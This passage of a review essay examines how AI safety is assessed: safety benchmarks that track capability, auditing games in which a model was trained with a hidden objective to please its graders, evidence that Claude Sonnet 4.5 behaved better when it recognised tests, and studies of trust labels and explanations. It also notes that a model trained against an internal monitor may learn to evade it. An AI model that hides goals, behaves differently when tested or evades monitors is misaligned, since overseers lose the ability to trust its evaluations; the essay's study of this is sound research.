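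| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not parroting the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make a weapon | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model, and then report the gain as progress on safety.

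The choice of scoring rule can decide which half a benchmark falls into. Suppose two models both know exactly how reliable they are. One is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence, and the other is right 90 percent of the time and reports 90 percent. They are equally honest about their uncertainty. But the Brier score, a common measure of the quality of probability estimates, is in effect the sum of two terms:

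(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The less accurate model gets a Brier score of 0.24 and the more accurate one gets 0.09, where lower is better. The difference comes entirely from accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the first term alone.

A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful to a buyer. A hospital wants a model that gets medical facts right, and it doesn't matter to patients whether that comes from safety research or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with where researchers should put their effort, and a problem that goes away with scale needs less of it. But for a buyer, greater capability makes some failures rarer and others worse. A stronger model makes fewer blunders but knows more about weapons, and it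 can recognise the right answer to a moral question without being disposed to act on it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 beats GPT-2 at almost everything, yet someone could reasonably judge it more dangerous because GPT-2 could never have helped design a weapon.

Later work confirms the overlap with capability and also finds that safety benchmarks often disagree with each other. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks after excluding those with unreliable or bunched-up scores. They expected benchmarks for the same concept to rank models similarly. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero. This pattern held for models released before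 and after October 2024. A good score on one bias test is therefore poor evidence of how a model will score on another. The benchmarks may still be well made, since "bias" may be several different things.

They also examined BBQ, which companies often report as their only test of bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that misreads the question. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had similarly found a correlation of 0.77 between capability and accuracy on the BBQ questions that do contain the answer. BBQ includes those questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported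 them as a safety result.

The same problem affects AI agents, which are models that take actions with tools instead of only answering questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. It ranked last on a measure from R-Judge, in which the model reads records of other agents' work and judges whether each record is safe. It recognised only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless. The two benchmarks test different behaviour, so they could both be right, but a developer who reported only the AgentHarm result could have presented Llama-3.1-8B as the safest of the 18 models.

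R-Judge's main score also rewards a model that uses no judgement. About 53 percent of R-Judge's records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 53 percent of the time, which gives it a score of 0.69 out of 1. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored did worse, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The program is like the test in the hospital example that safe and unsafe systems pass equally often, but a buyer couldn't tell that from its score alone.

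Wang and colleagues also show that correlations in studies of this kind, including their own, can disappear when more models are tested. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models it was 0.02. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are stronger evidence for a correlation of 0.8 than for one of −0.3.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that safety and capability are only partly correlated. The review also found that training aimed specifically at safety made agents less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. So developers can make real progress on safety, and some benchmarks would detect it. The review also notes that several of the field's most-cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after outsiders re-audited them.

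### Looking inside the model

Anthropic hopes that interpretability can expose what behavioural tests miss. Researchers have tested this with auditing games, in which the organisers make a model unsafe themselves and then see whether auditors notice, so these games also come closest to measuring *u*.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known auditing game. They trained a model with a hidden aim of doing whatever it believed the automated graders used in its training would rate highly, even where the graders were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

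The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, each ideally representing one recognisable idea. But the teams also studied the model's behaviour and searched its training data, so the game is clearer evidence for the value of deep access than for the value of interpretability. The sample is also so small that, even if the four teams were drawn at random from all possible auditors, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. All four teams also examined the same flaw in the same model.

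It is harder to tell whether tools that find planted flaws can also explain behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), including Marks, tested this in *Would this change your answer?*. They had an AI agent search ordinary conversations for odd behaviour and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers, making the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled it.

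Karvonen and colleagues then gave a second AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes the agent could also use one of three interpretability tools: a sparse autoencoder, a system that describes internal activity in plain English, or one that answers questions about it. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the agent's predictions here for either of the two models under study. The result was the same when the researchers used other companies' models to make the predictions. The tools' output misled the agent about as often as it helped. It usually included both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The researchers found an explicit causal statement in the plain-English descriptions for only 0.6 percent of the edits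 that changed the behaviour.

This result shows that success with planted flaws need not carry over to other cases. A flaw that researchers train into a model on purpose may leave a clearer mark than one that arises by accident, in which case auditing games would overstate how often auditors catch real flaws. The result doesn't show that the tools would miss a dangerous aim, though. The agent could read the whole conversation, which may already have contained most of the useful clues, and the researchers did not let it change the model's internal activity to see what happened. Predicting the effect of a renamed parameter is also very different from detecting a plot.

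Anthropic already uses interpretability when it assesses models before release. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers investigated whether the model was behaving well because it recognised the tests. They compared its internal activity on text that resembled a test with its activity on text that resembled real use, and took the difference as a signal of evaluation awareness. Then they suppressed that signal while the model was running, a technique called steering. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which suggests that recognising the tests had been improving the results. This evidence is only suggestive, because changing a model's activity can also disturb its behaviour for unrelated reasons, but no behavioural test could have supplied it. In a talk on this work, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that the simple steering had worked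 better than more complex methods.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, has given up trying to work out a model's whole mechanism and now focuses on specific safety problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that it used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account of those mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but the team says they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

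Lindsey also gives a positive reason for the change. When a model does something harmful, investigators want to know what it was "thinking" at the time, and its internals may be the best record. This use is more modest than certifying a model in advance. An investigator who knows that something went wrong, and roughly when, has much less to search than an auditor who must rule out every possible fault.

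Some critics think the original goal was a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, and Laura Hiscott argue that a large model is a complex system like the weather or a brain. Its behaviour comes from very many small interactions, so they expect any account short enough for a person to follow to leave out too much. They would rather study broad patterns of activity across the network than trace individual mechanisms. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, lists their essay among the critiques of the field, which it estimates has 100 to 200 full-time researchers.

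Meteorologists can forecast a storm without explaining every gust, and a safety monitor similarly doesn't have to explain everything a model does in order to flag deception. The comparison is limited, though, because a partial explanation alone can't flag deception reliably when the deception may be in the part that nobody has explained. If a tool finds no sign of a hidden aim, the model may have none, or the tool may not represent it. Barnett and Thiergart describe the same asymmetry for tests of ability.

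A false explanation can also be harmful in itself. A doctor who believed the ward system's explanation about falling oxygen could misread every later warning. Whether such an explanation would reassure lay people is a separate question from whether it is true.

### Whether imperfect checks add up

Nanda replies to this kind of scepticism in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no available method is reliable enough alone, and that interpretability belongs in a set of defences that each catch some of what the others miss. In the hospital example, suppose that 95 percent of safe systems and 60 percent of unsafe ones pass each of two lenient tests. If the tests make their mistakes independently, only 36 percent of unsafe systems pass both. The hospital can then be 95.8 percent confident in a system that passes both, which is just over the 95.2 percent it needs,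 so the two tests together justify adoption, though neither would alone. However, almost one in ten safe systems now fails at least one test.

This result holds only if the two tests' errors do not coincide. If the same unsafe systems pass both tests and the same safe ones fail both, the second test adds nothing and confidence stays at 93.4 percent. Even a little overlap spoils the result here. If an unsafe system that has passed one test passes the other 70 percent of the time instead of 60, confidence after two passes is 95.1 percent, and the hospital should still say no.

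Many AI tests probably share their errors. A model that can tell when it is being tested may pass a dozen behavioural tests for that same reason, so the dozen passes together are little more evidence than one. Tests can also share errors through their scoring. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring method was a better predictor than a shared subject of how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models. The effect was strongest for benchmarks in which another language model grades the answers. If that grader scores some models too generously, every benchmark that uses it will overrate the same models.

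Checks of a model's internals are appealing partly because they should fail for different reasons than behavioural tests do. A model that behaves perfectly in a test could still show internal signs of recognising the test, as the work on Sonnet 4.5 suggests. But developers can accidentally destroy this independence if they keep training a model until the internal monitor stops flagging it. The model may become honest, or it may learn to evade the monitor, in which case it will pass both kinds of check. A developer who wants the internal check to count as separate evidence would have to keep it out of training.

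Researchers could measure how much the errors overlap by planting a range of flaws in a batch of models, running the behavioural tests and the internal checks on all of them, and counting how many get past both. With the figures in the hospital's example, that share would have to be under about 41 percent. Given the results of Karvonen and colleagues, researchers would also need to include flaws that nobody had planted, and they would first need some other way of knowing that those flaws were there.

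## Experiments with certificates, seals and trust labels

Most people will never read an audit report, so if an audit changes their trust at all, it will probably do so through a label on the product. In five studies published since 2023, researchers tested how lay people respond to such labels on AI systems, and the results conflict.

### Labels that raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a sample of 302 Swiss adults that matched the national population in age and gender. Each respondent picked one low-stakes use of AI (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices) and one high-stakes use (diagnosing an illness, screening job applicants or approving a loan). They rated their trust in both systems from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate with 35 criteria for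 digital services, and asked respondents to rate both systems again as if the systems had earned the label.

Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use them rose from 53 to 61 for high-stakes systems and from 72 to 76 for low-stakes ones. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels have a larger effect when the stakes are high. This is true of the gains in points, but people's changes in trust also varied more at high stakes. Relative to that variation, the gains in trust were almost identical, at 0.51 standard deviations for high-stakes systems and 0.50 for low-stakes ones. The gains in willingness to use still differed clearly, at 0.48 and 0.27.

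The researchers also interviewed 12 people, who noticed that the label included no measure of accuracy. One wanted to know whether an AI had been right 99 percent of the time or only 80. Some worried that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". The survey suggests that this worry was reasonable. About 71 percent of respondents said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had the label, but only 55 percent agreed that the label addressed their concerns. So at least 15 percent said the label would make them more likely to accept a decision, but did not agree that it addressed their concerns.

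*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects when it compared people who saw a label with people who did not. In the first experiment, 128 people recruited mainly through social media imagined applying for a job at a company that screens applicants with an AI system. A label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and intention to use it by 1.1 points. In the second experiment, with 232 people, a simple label raised trust in competence by 2.1 points, and one that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.6.

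The third experiment had the best sample, 846 people representative of the UK by age, gender and ethnicity. Those who saw the detailed label rated the system's competence 5.06 on average, compared with 4.27 among those who didn't, a gap of about 0.65 standard deviations. This was less than a third of the same label's effect in the second experiment, whose participants were 28 on average and mostly lived in Germany. The label worked about equally well for high-stakes systems, which screened job or university applications, and for low-stakes ones, which recommended music or television series.

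*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a graded label on 100 people in Germany and Austria, who each rated eight imaginary smart fridges and eight imaginary voice assistants. A red, yellow or green light meant that a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI to a low, intermediate or high degree, and some products had no label. Trust, acceptance, intention to use and willingness to pay all rose with the grade, while advertising slogans made no difference.

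Pfeuffer reports the result for trust as a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The ratings were about 10²³¹ times more likely if the grade mattered than if it didn't. This is overwhelming evidence that the grade affected trust, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. The grades also made more difference to people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly. If this holds up, labels have less influence on people who think they know little about AI, even though they most need help judging AI products.

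### Seals that made little difference

In the preregistered online study *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in AI systems. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants understood seals for formal verification the least, although verification was what they most wanted.

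Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. For example, a proof could guarantee that a robo-advisor, a program that invests customers' money, never recommends a risky portfolio to a client who asked for a safe one. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a certificate for good working practices, so it ought to earn more trust.

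In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an online bank's adviser to invest. (The abstract says €10,000, but the method section and results show €100,000.) They randomly assigned each participant to one of four advisers.

| Adviser | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
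|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information about quality | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither kind of assurance raised trust in the AI adviser. The 95 percent confidence interval for the certificate's effect runs from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of about 0.1. People who saw the verified adviser did feel they had a clearer idea of how it worked, although the study materials had not explained formal verification in detail.

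Tausch and colleagues give the investment results more weight. Their title asks whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", and their abstract notes that the median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified adviser than with the unassured one. But the difference was not statistically significant. If assurance had no effect, chance would produce differences in the average investment at least as large as those observed about 54 percent of the time. A second test, comparing the ranks of the investments, gave 42 percent. The data are compatible with people investing anywhere from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more with the verified adviser than with the unassured one. Because people favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, the median could also change a lot if only a few people chose differently.

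The researchers then told half of the participants that the adviser had earned 10 percent a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 percent a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss. Tausch and colleagues find this worrying, because returns depend heavily on the market and a proof is better evidence of an adviser's quality. That's a little harsh, since participants were told that the result was due to the investment strategy as well as the market, so the returns were some evidence about the adviser. Still, one client's returns are weak evidence, and people responded to them far more than to a mathematical proof.

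### Why the results differ

Scharowski and colleagues asked the same people for both ratings and, between the two, asked whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Respondents could easily guess what the researchers expected, and some may have raised their second rating to be consistent or helpful. In the robo-advisor study, each person saw only one adviser, so they had nothing to compare it with.

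This explanation is incomplete, because de Almeida and colleagues also compared different people and found the largest effects. Small samples can't explain the conflict either. In the Swiss survey, the gain at high stakes was about 0.3 standard deviations of people's initial ratings, while the robo-advisor data make a gain of more than about 0.13 from the certificate unlikely.

The wording probably matters more. Participants with the certified robo-advisor read that TÜV, a technical inspection body Germans know from car inspections, had tested it and that it followed appropriate processes. They also read that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". In the British experiment, people with the labelled system read that a panel of experts had checked it against criteria for trustworthy AI, and they saw no such warning. The comparison group read that some AI systems had earned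 a label and that theirs "has not received a certification label". Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore exist because the comparison group lost trust. But that can't explain the even larger effects in the two earlier experiments, where the comparison group saw no label.

The warning about FinBot may have cancelled the certificate's effect. If so, labels persuade partly because people assume the audit covered more than it did. The five studies cannot establish this, because none of them varied only the warning. An experiment that did so would be inexpensive, and important for anyone who designs a label.

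Wischnewski and colleagues found that trust in the issuer explains some differences between people, but it doesn't explain the differences between studies well. TÜV is a household name in Germany and its certificate had no effect, while the British participants responded strongly to a label from an unnamed foundation. Even the differences between people may not be due to trust in the issuer, because researchers can't easily assign people at random to trust an institution, and those who trust the issuer may respond more to official signs of any kind. The Swiss interviewees did say they wanted an issuer with no financial ties to the firms it certifies.

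Another explanation is that a label's effect depends on how much people trust the system to begin with. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory of a "trust tipping point", on which labels help moderately trustworthy systems most and do less at either extreme. The figures here don't fit this theory well. The robo-advisor without a certificate scored 3.16 out of 5, equivalent to about 54 on a scale from 0 to 100. That is near the middle of the scale, yet the certificate added nothing. The low-stakes systems in the Swiss survey started further from the middle, at 67, and still gained.

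Pfeuffer's graded labels had an advantage over a pass-or-fail seal because participants saw all three grades many times within a few minutes, on products they knew almost nothing else about. They had little except the colour to base a rating on. A shopper who sees one seal among prices, reviews and familiar brands might hardly notice it.

None of the five studies put participants' own money at risk or gave them a working system to rely on. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) shows that stated intentions can be a poor guide to behaviour. Some of its 2,610 participants saw a warning that an AI system was sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with its users. The warning lowered their trust in the system's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and in its performance by 0.11, and they said they were less likely to return to it. But the warning had little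 effect on how much the system's advice influenced them. A seal might similarly raise trust ratings without changing what people do.

Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals may affect people's behaviour unconsciously without changing the trust they report. But they propose this to explain a difference in investment that may not exist.

### What people conclude from a missing label

In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow light. The paper describes an earlier experiment with data security labels that had the same result. In that experiment, people rated the unlabelled products before seeing any labels, so they might have chosen the middle of the scale for lack of a better option. The newer study mixed labelled and unlabelled products, and the pattern remained.

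Pfeuffer calls this a bias and thinks it shows the law should require graded labels. But a middling rating is a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing about a product. The experiment had equal numbers of red, yellow and green products, so the average labelled product was yellow.

Buyers' guess that an unlabelled product is yellow becomes a mistake when companies can choose whether to show their label. Suppose the market has 100 products of each of the three colours. The makers of the red products all do better by removing the label, so buyers overtrust every unlabelled product, because all of them are red. If buyers treated unlabelled products as red, hiding the label would gain nothing. Pfeuffer's result therefore does support compulsory labels, at least until buyers learn to be suspicious of a missing one. With a voluntary pass-or-fail seal, buyers face this problem from the start,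 because no product is marked as having failed.

De Almeida and colleagues found that labelling one AI system can make people more suspicious of another that has no label. In their British experiment, everyone rated two systems. Half of the participants saw one system with a label and one without, and the rest saw two without. The first group rated the unlabelled system's competence at 3.92, compared with 4.21 in the second group, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. They were also less inclined to use it (3.03 compared with 3.32), but their sense that it meant well was not significantly lower. Both competence ratings are close to 4, the middle of the scale, so this is compatible with what Pfeuffer found.

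This spillover is desirable if the label is missing because the system failed its audit, but people will undertrust a system whose developer is a small company that can't afford an audit or is still waiting for one. The participants couldn't tell why the label was missing. The effect may also be weaker in ordinary life, because real products seldom carry a notice that they have no certificate.

But labels did not affect what people thought of the company. Pfeuffer found that the brand ratings were about 25 times more likely if the grade had no effect on them than if it did. Participants had seen each brand only once before they rated it, so repeated exposure might change this. If it doesn't, a red light will reduce a product's sales somewhat but do little harm to the company's reputation.

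### Testing whether the trust is warranted

All the systems in these studies were hypothetical, and Pfeuffer assigned the grades at random to separate the label's effect from the product's. An accurate label would therefore have produced the same results as an undeserved one. This matters because firms in other industries have received seals they did not deserve.

Labels create warranted trust only if good systems are more likely to get them. Suppose good systems pass an audit with probability *p* and bad ones with probability *u*, and that people's average trust is *L* when they see a label and *N* when they don't. Then the label makes people trust good systems more than bad ones by

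(*p* − *u*) × (*L* − *N*)

The label studies estimate only the second bracket. In the British experiment, *L* was 5.06 and *N* was 4.27. Suppose an auditor awarded that label using the lenient test described earlier, which 95 percent of safe systems and 60 percent of unsafe ones pass. Trust would average 5.02 for safe systems and 4.74 for unsafe ones. With the strict test, which only 20 percent of unsafe systems pass, the averages would be 5.02 and 4.43. If an auditor passed 95 percent of both kinds, both averages would be 5.02, and the label would still look like a success in any study that measured only whether it raised trust.

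A more persuasive label therefore multiplies the audit's effect. This helps if the audit is strict, but if the audit can't tell good systems from bad ones, it only produces more unwarranted trust. Ideally, *L* would depend on the audit, so that people trusted a strict auditor's label more than a lenient one's. Wischnewski and colleagues' finding about issuers suggests that people do trust some issuers' labels more than others, but nobody knows whether the issuers they trust more are the stricter ones.

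The experiment that Jacovi and colleagues proposed could be extended to measure all of this together. Researchers could build several dozen versions of an AI system that predicts something with a known answer, such as whether past borrowers repaid their loans, and handicap half of the versions. Independent auditors would test every version without knowing which were handicapped, and award a label to those that passed. Each participant would get €10 and a randomly assigned version, and decide how much of the money to bet on its predictions, keeping any winnings. Only half of the participants would see the audit result.

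The main outcome is the difference between the average bet on good systems and the average bet on bad ones. If this difference is larger among people who saw the audit result, the label has created warranted trust. If people bet more on good and bad systems alike, the extra trust is unwarranted. The study needs a group that doesn't see the result because people may notice a system's quality for themselves. If bets resemble the trust ratings in the British experiment, the study would need about 2,400 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of the lenient test, and about 500 for the strict one. The experiment on sycophancy warnings had more participants than either test would require.

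Researchers could also have a careful and a careless organisation award labels, and show participants how the systems each had previously certified turned out. If participants bet as much on the careless organisation's label as on the careful one's, their trust in the issuer is not warranted either.

Participants should also make several bets and learn the result of each, since users of a real system gain experience with it. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarises research in which an unreliable system lost more trust if it had been certified, because the certificate had raised people's expectations. Tausch and colleagues looked for the same backlash after their robo-advisor lost money and found no clear sign of it. Even if the backlash is real, it would correct the trust only of people who can see the system's mistakes. A nurse often can, but a job applicant whom the AI wrongly rejected probably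 can't.

The same design could work with real products. Know Center (2026), for example, offers a "Trustworthy AI" seal for AI tools, services, systems and models. Companies applying for a seal like this could agree beforehand to let researchers show the audit result to a random half of their website visitors, and then record who signed up, who kept using the product and how often it failed them. Companies that expect to fail the audit would be hard to recruit, since they would have to agree to tell half of their potential customers about it. A regulator that made audits compulsory could solve this by requiring companies to take part in the experiment.

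## Experiments with explanations and views inside the model

Unlike a certificate, an explanation gives people a reason they can judge for themselves. If people can recognise a bad reason, explanations might raise trust only where the system deserves it. Most researchers, though, have measured only whether explanations raise trust.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it (95 percent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). About 4 percent of the variation in trust, the square of the correlation, goes along with explainability. In an experiment where half of the participants saw an explanation, a correlation of this size would mean a gap in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations. A randomly chosen participant who had seen the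 explanation would then be more trusting than a randomly chosen one who hadn't about 61 percent of the time.

This average doesn't show whether the trust was warranted. If half of the systems were good, the average would be the same whether explanations raised trust by 0.4 standard deviations in good and bad systems alike, or by 0.8 in good systems and not at all in bad ones. Two thirds of the studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires, so they show little about what people did.

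People may also trust a system for reasons unrelated to its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents could see how a digital tool had calculated their carbon footprints. The residents liked the details, but they trusted the tool mostly because researchers, rather than a company, had built it.

### Persuasive and informative explanations

An explanation is persuasive if it leads people to accept more of a system's outputs, and informative if it helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose people accept a share *a* of the right outputs and a share *b* of the wrong ones. A purely persuasive explanation raises *a* and *b* together, while an informative one increases the gap, *a* − *b*. Many explanations probably do some of both.

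Neither property is the same as accuracy. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes between explanations that seem plausible to people, those that faithfully reflect the model's computation, and those that help people with their tasks. The ward system's explanations could be unfaithful but still informative if they were less convincing for wrong warnings than for right ones.

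### Showing people a chatbot's internal traits

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) ran one of the first experiments to show lay users measurements from inside a language model. They asked 80 Americans to write instructions for a chatbot that would support people emotionally in difficult times. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a circular diagram predicting how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. The other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions.

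To measure a trait, the researchers had a language model write five pairs of opposite instructions. For empathy, one instruction asked for compassion and its opposite asked for detachment. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the small open model behind the chatbot, then answered 40 questions under each instruction. The researchers used another language model to filter out answers that did not show the intended behaviour. They averaged Llama's internal activity over the remaining answers on each side and subtracted one average from the other. The result, **b**, is a list of numbers that describes a direction in the model's internal activity, which for empathy runs from cold to warm.

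When a user submitted instructions, the researchers recorded the model's activity at the last word or word fragment as another list, **a**. They then computed how far **a** points in the direction of **b**:

score = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the length of **b**. Finally, the researchers rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, using instructions designed to produce each trait or its opposite as strongly as possible.

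The researchers checked the scores on instructions that a language model had written to express each trait at a level from 1 to 5. The intended level explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the scores for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, but about 56 percent for sycophancy and only 34 percent for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. So the scores were least reliable for hallucination, a fault that users would very much want to know about. The check also didn't compare the scores with how a user's chatbot went on to behave.

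The evidence that the diagram raised trust is weak. After ten minutes of chatting, average trust was 5.60 out of 7 among people who had seen the diagram and 5.13 among the others. Karny and colleagues conclude that the diagram significantly increased trust, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 percent of the time. But the diagram group had trusted their chatbots more before seeing it, by about 0.3 standard deviations. That earlier gap could easily be due to chance, but when the researchers compared how much each person's trust had changed, they found no significant difference between the groups. The final gap was also the only significant result among ten comparisons. If nothing had any effect and the ten were independent, at least one would come out significant about 40 percent of the time.

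The experiment also can't show whether the diagram helped people predict how their chatbot would behave, because participants predicted its traits only before they saw the diagram. Afterwards they just rated how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour. Participants who had seen the diagram were no more confident than the others, revised their instructions about as often, and ended up with similar chatbots, but they still rated the diagram 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness.

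Karny and colleagues argue that users need such a tool because participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Many of these gaps may come from differences between the scales. Participants rated traits from 0 to 10, while the scores depended on the most extreme instructions the researchers had generated, so a "7" may not mean the same thing on both. Participants did have some idea of which instructions produced which traits. For empathy, for example, their predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the scores.

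If the diagram did raise trust, the extra trust was probably not warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. Judging by the scores, the two groups' chatbots were about equally good, so better chatbots can't have caused the increase. The diagram might still help in particular cases. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw in the diagram that the chatbot would give them little weight, and then got false information from it. Researchers could find out how often this happens by showing some users the diagram of somebody else's chatbot. If those users trusted their chatbots just as much, the diagram would be raising trust without informing users about their own chatbots.

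### Accepting right and wrong answers

Researchers need to know which outputs are wrong to test whether an explanation is informative. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam and answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

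The experiment had five conditions, with 25 people randomly assigned to each. One group saw only the model's answer. A second group also saw the model's reasoning trace (its chain of thought), and a third saw the answer with a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw an explanation that another model had written afterwards. One group's explanation argued only that the answer was right, and the other's argued both for and against it.

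Palod and colleagues report how many of the right answers people accepted and how many of their judgments were correct. These two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were right, the accuracy *A* of people's judgments is the average of *a* and 1 − *b*, so

*b* = 1 + *a* − 2*A*

For the answer alone, this is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or 53.3 percent.

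| What people saw | Judgments that were correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 points |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 points |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 points |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

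In another table, Palod and colleagues give the share of wrong answers accepted directly, with slightly different figures of 54, 54, 51, 58 and 47 percent.

Their own figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", raising acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, or not at all on the direct figures. The one-sided explanation fits their description better, raising acceptance by 14 points for right answers and 5 for wrong ones, but it still widened the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers.

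Palod and colleagues also say that traces and explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but this share was highest of the five conditions, at 47.3 percent, when people saw only the answer. It was 41.9 percent with the trace, 43.9 with the one-sided explanation, and 40.9 with the arguments for and against. They suggest that people did badly with the answer alone because they had nothing else to judge it by. That is probably true, but it means that the explanations helped.

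Whether a persuasive explanation does more harm than good depends on the stakes and on how often the system is right. Taken at face value, the figures for the one-sided explanation imply that, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it does more harm than good if the harm from accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.8 times the benefit of accepting a right one. If the system were right nine times out of ten and people responded in the same way, the harm would have to be more than about 25 times the benefit. A one-sided explanation could therefore be harmless in a homework app but dangerous on a hospital ward.

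All of these differences could be due to chance, however, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The drop from 53 to 47 percent with arguments for and against has a margin of error of about 14 points, even if we treat one person's four judgments as independent. The researchers would have needed about 240 people per group to detect a difference of this size reliably. The experiment therefore doesn't show that arguments on both sides help or that traces mislead people.

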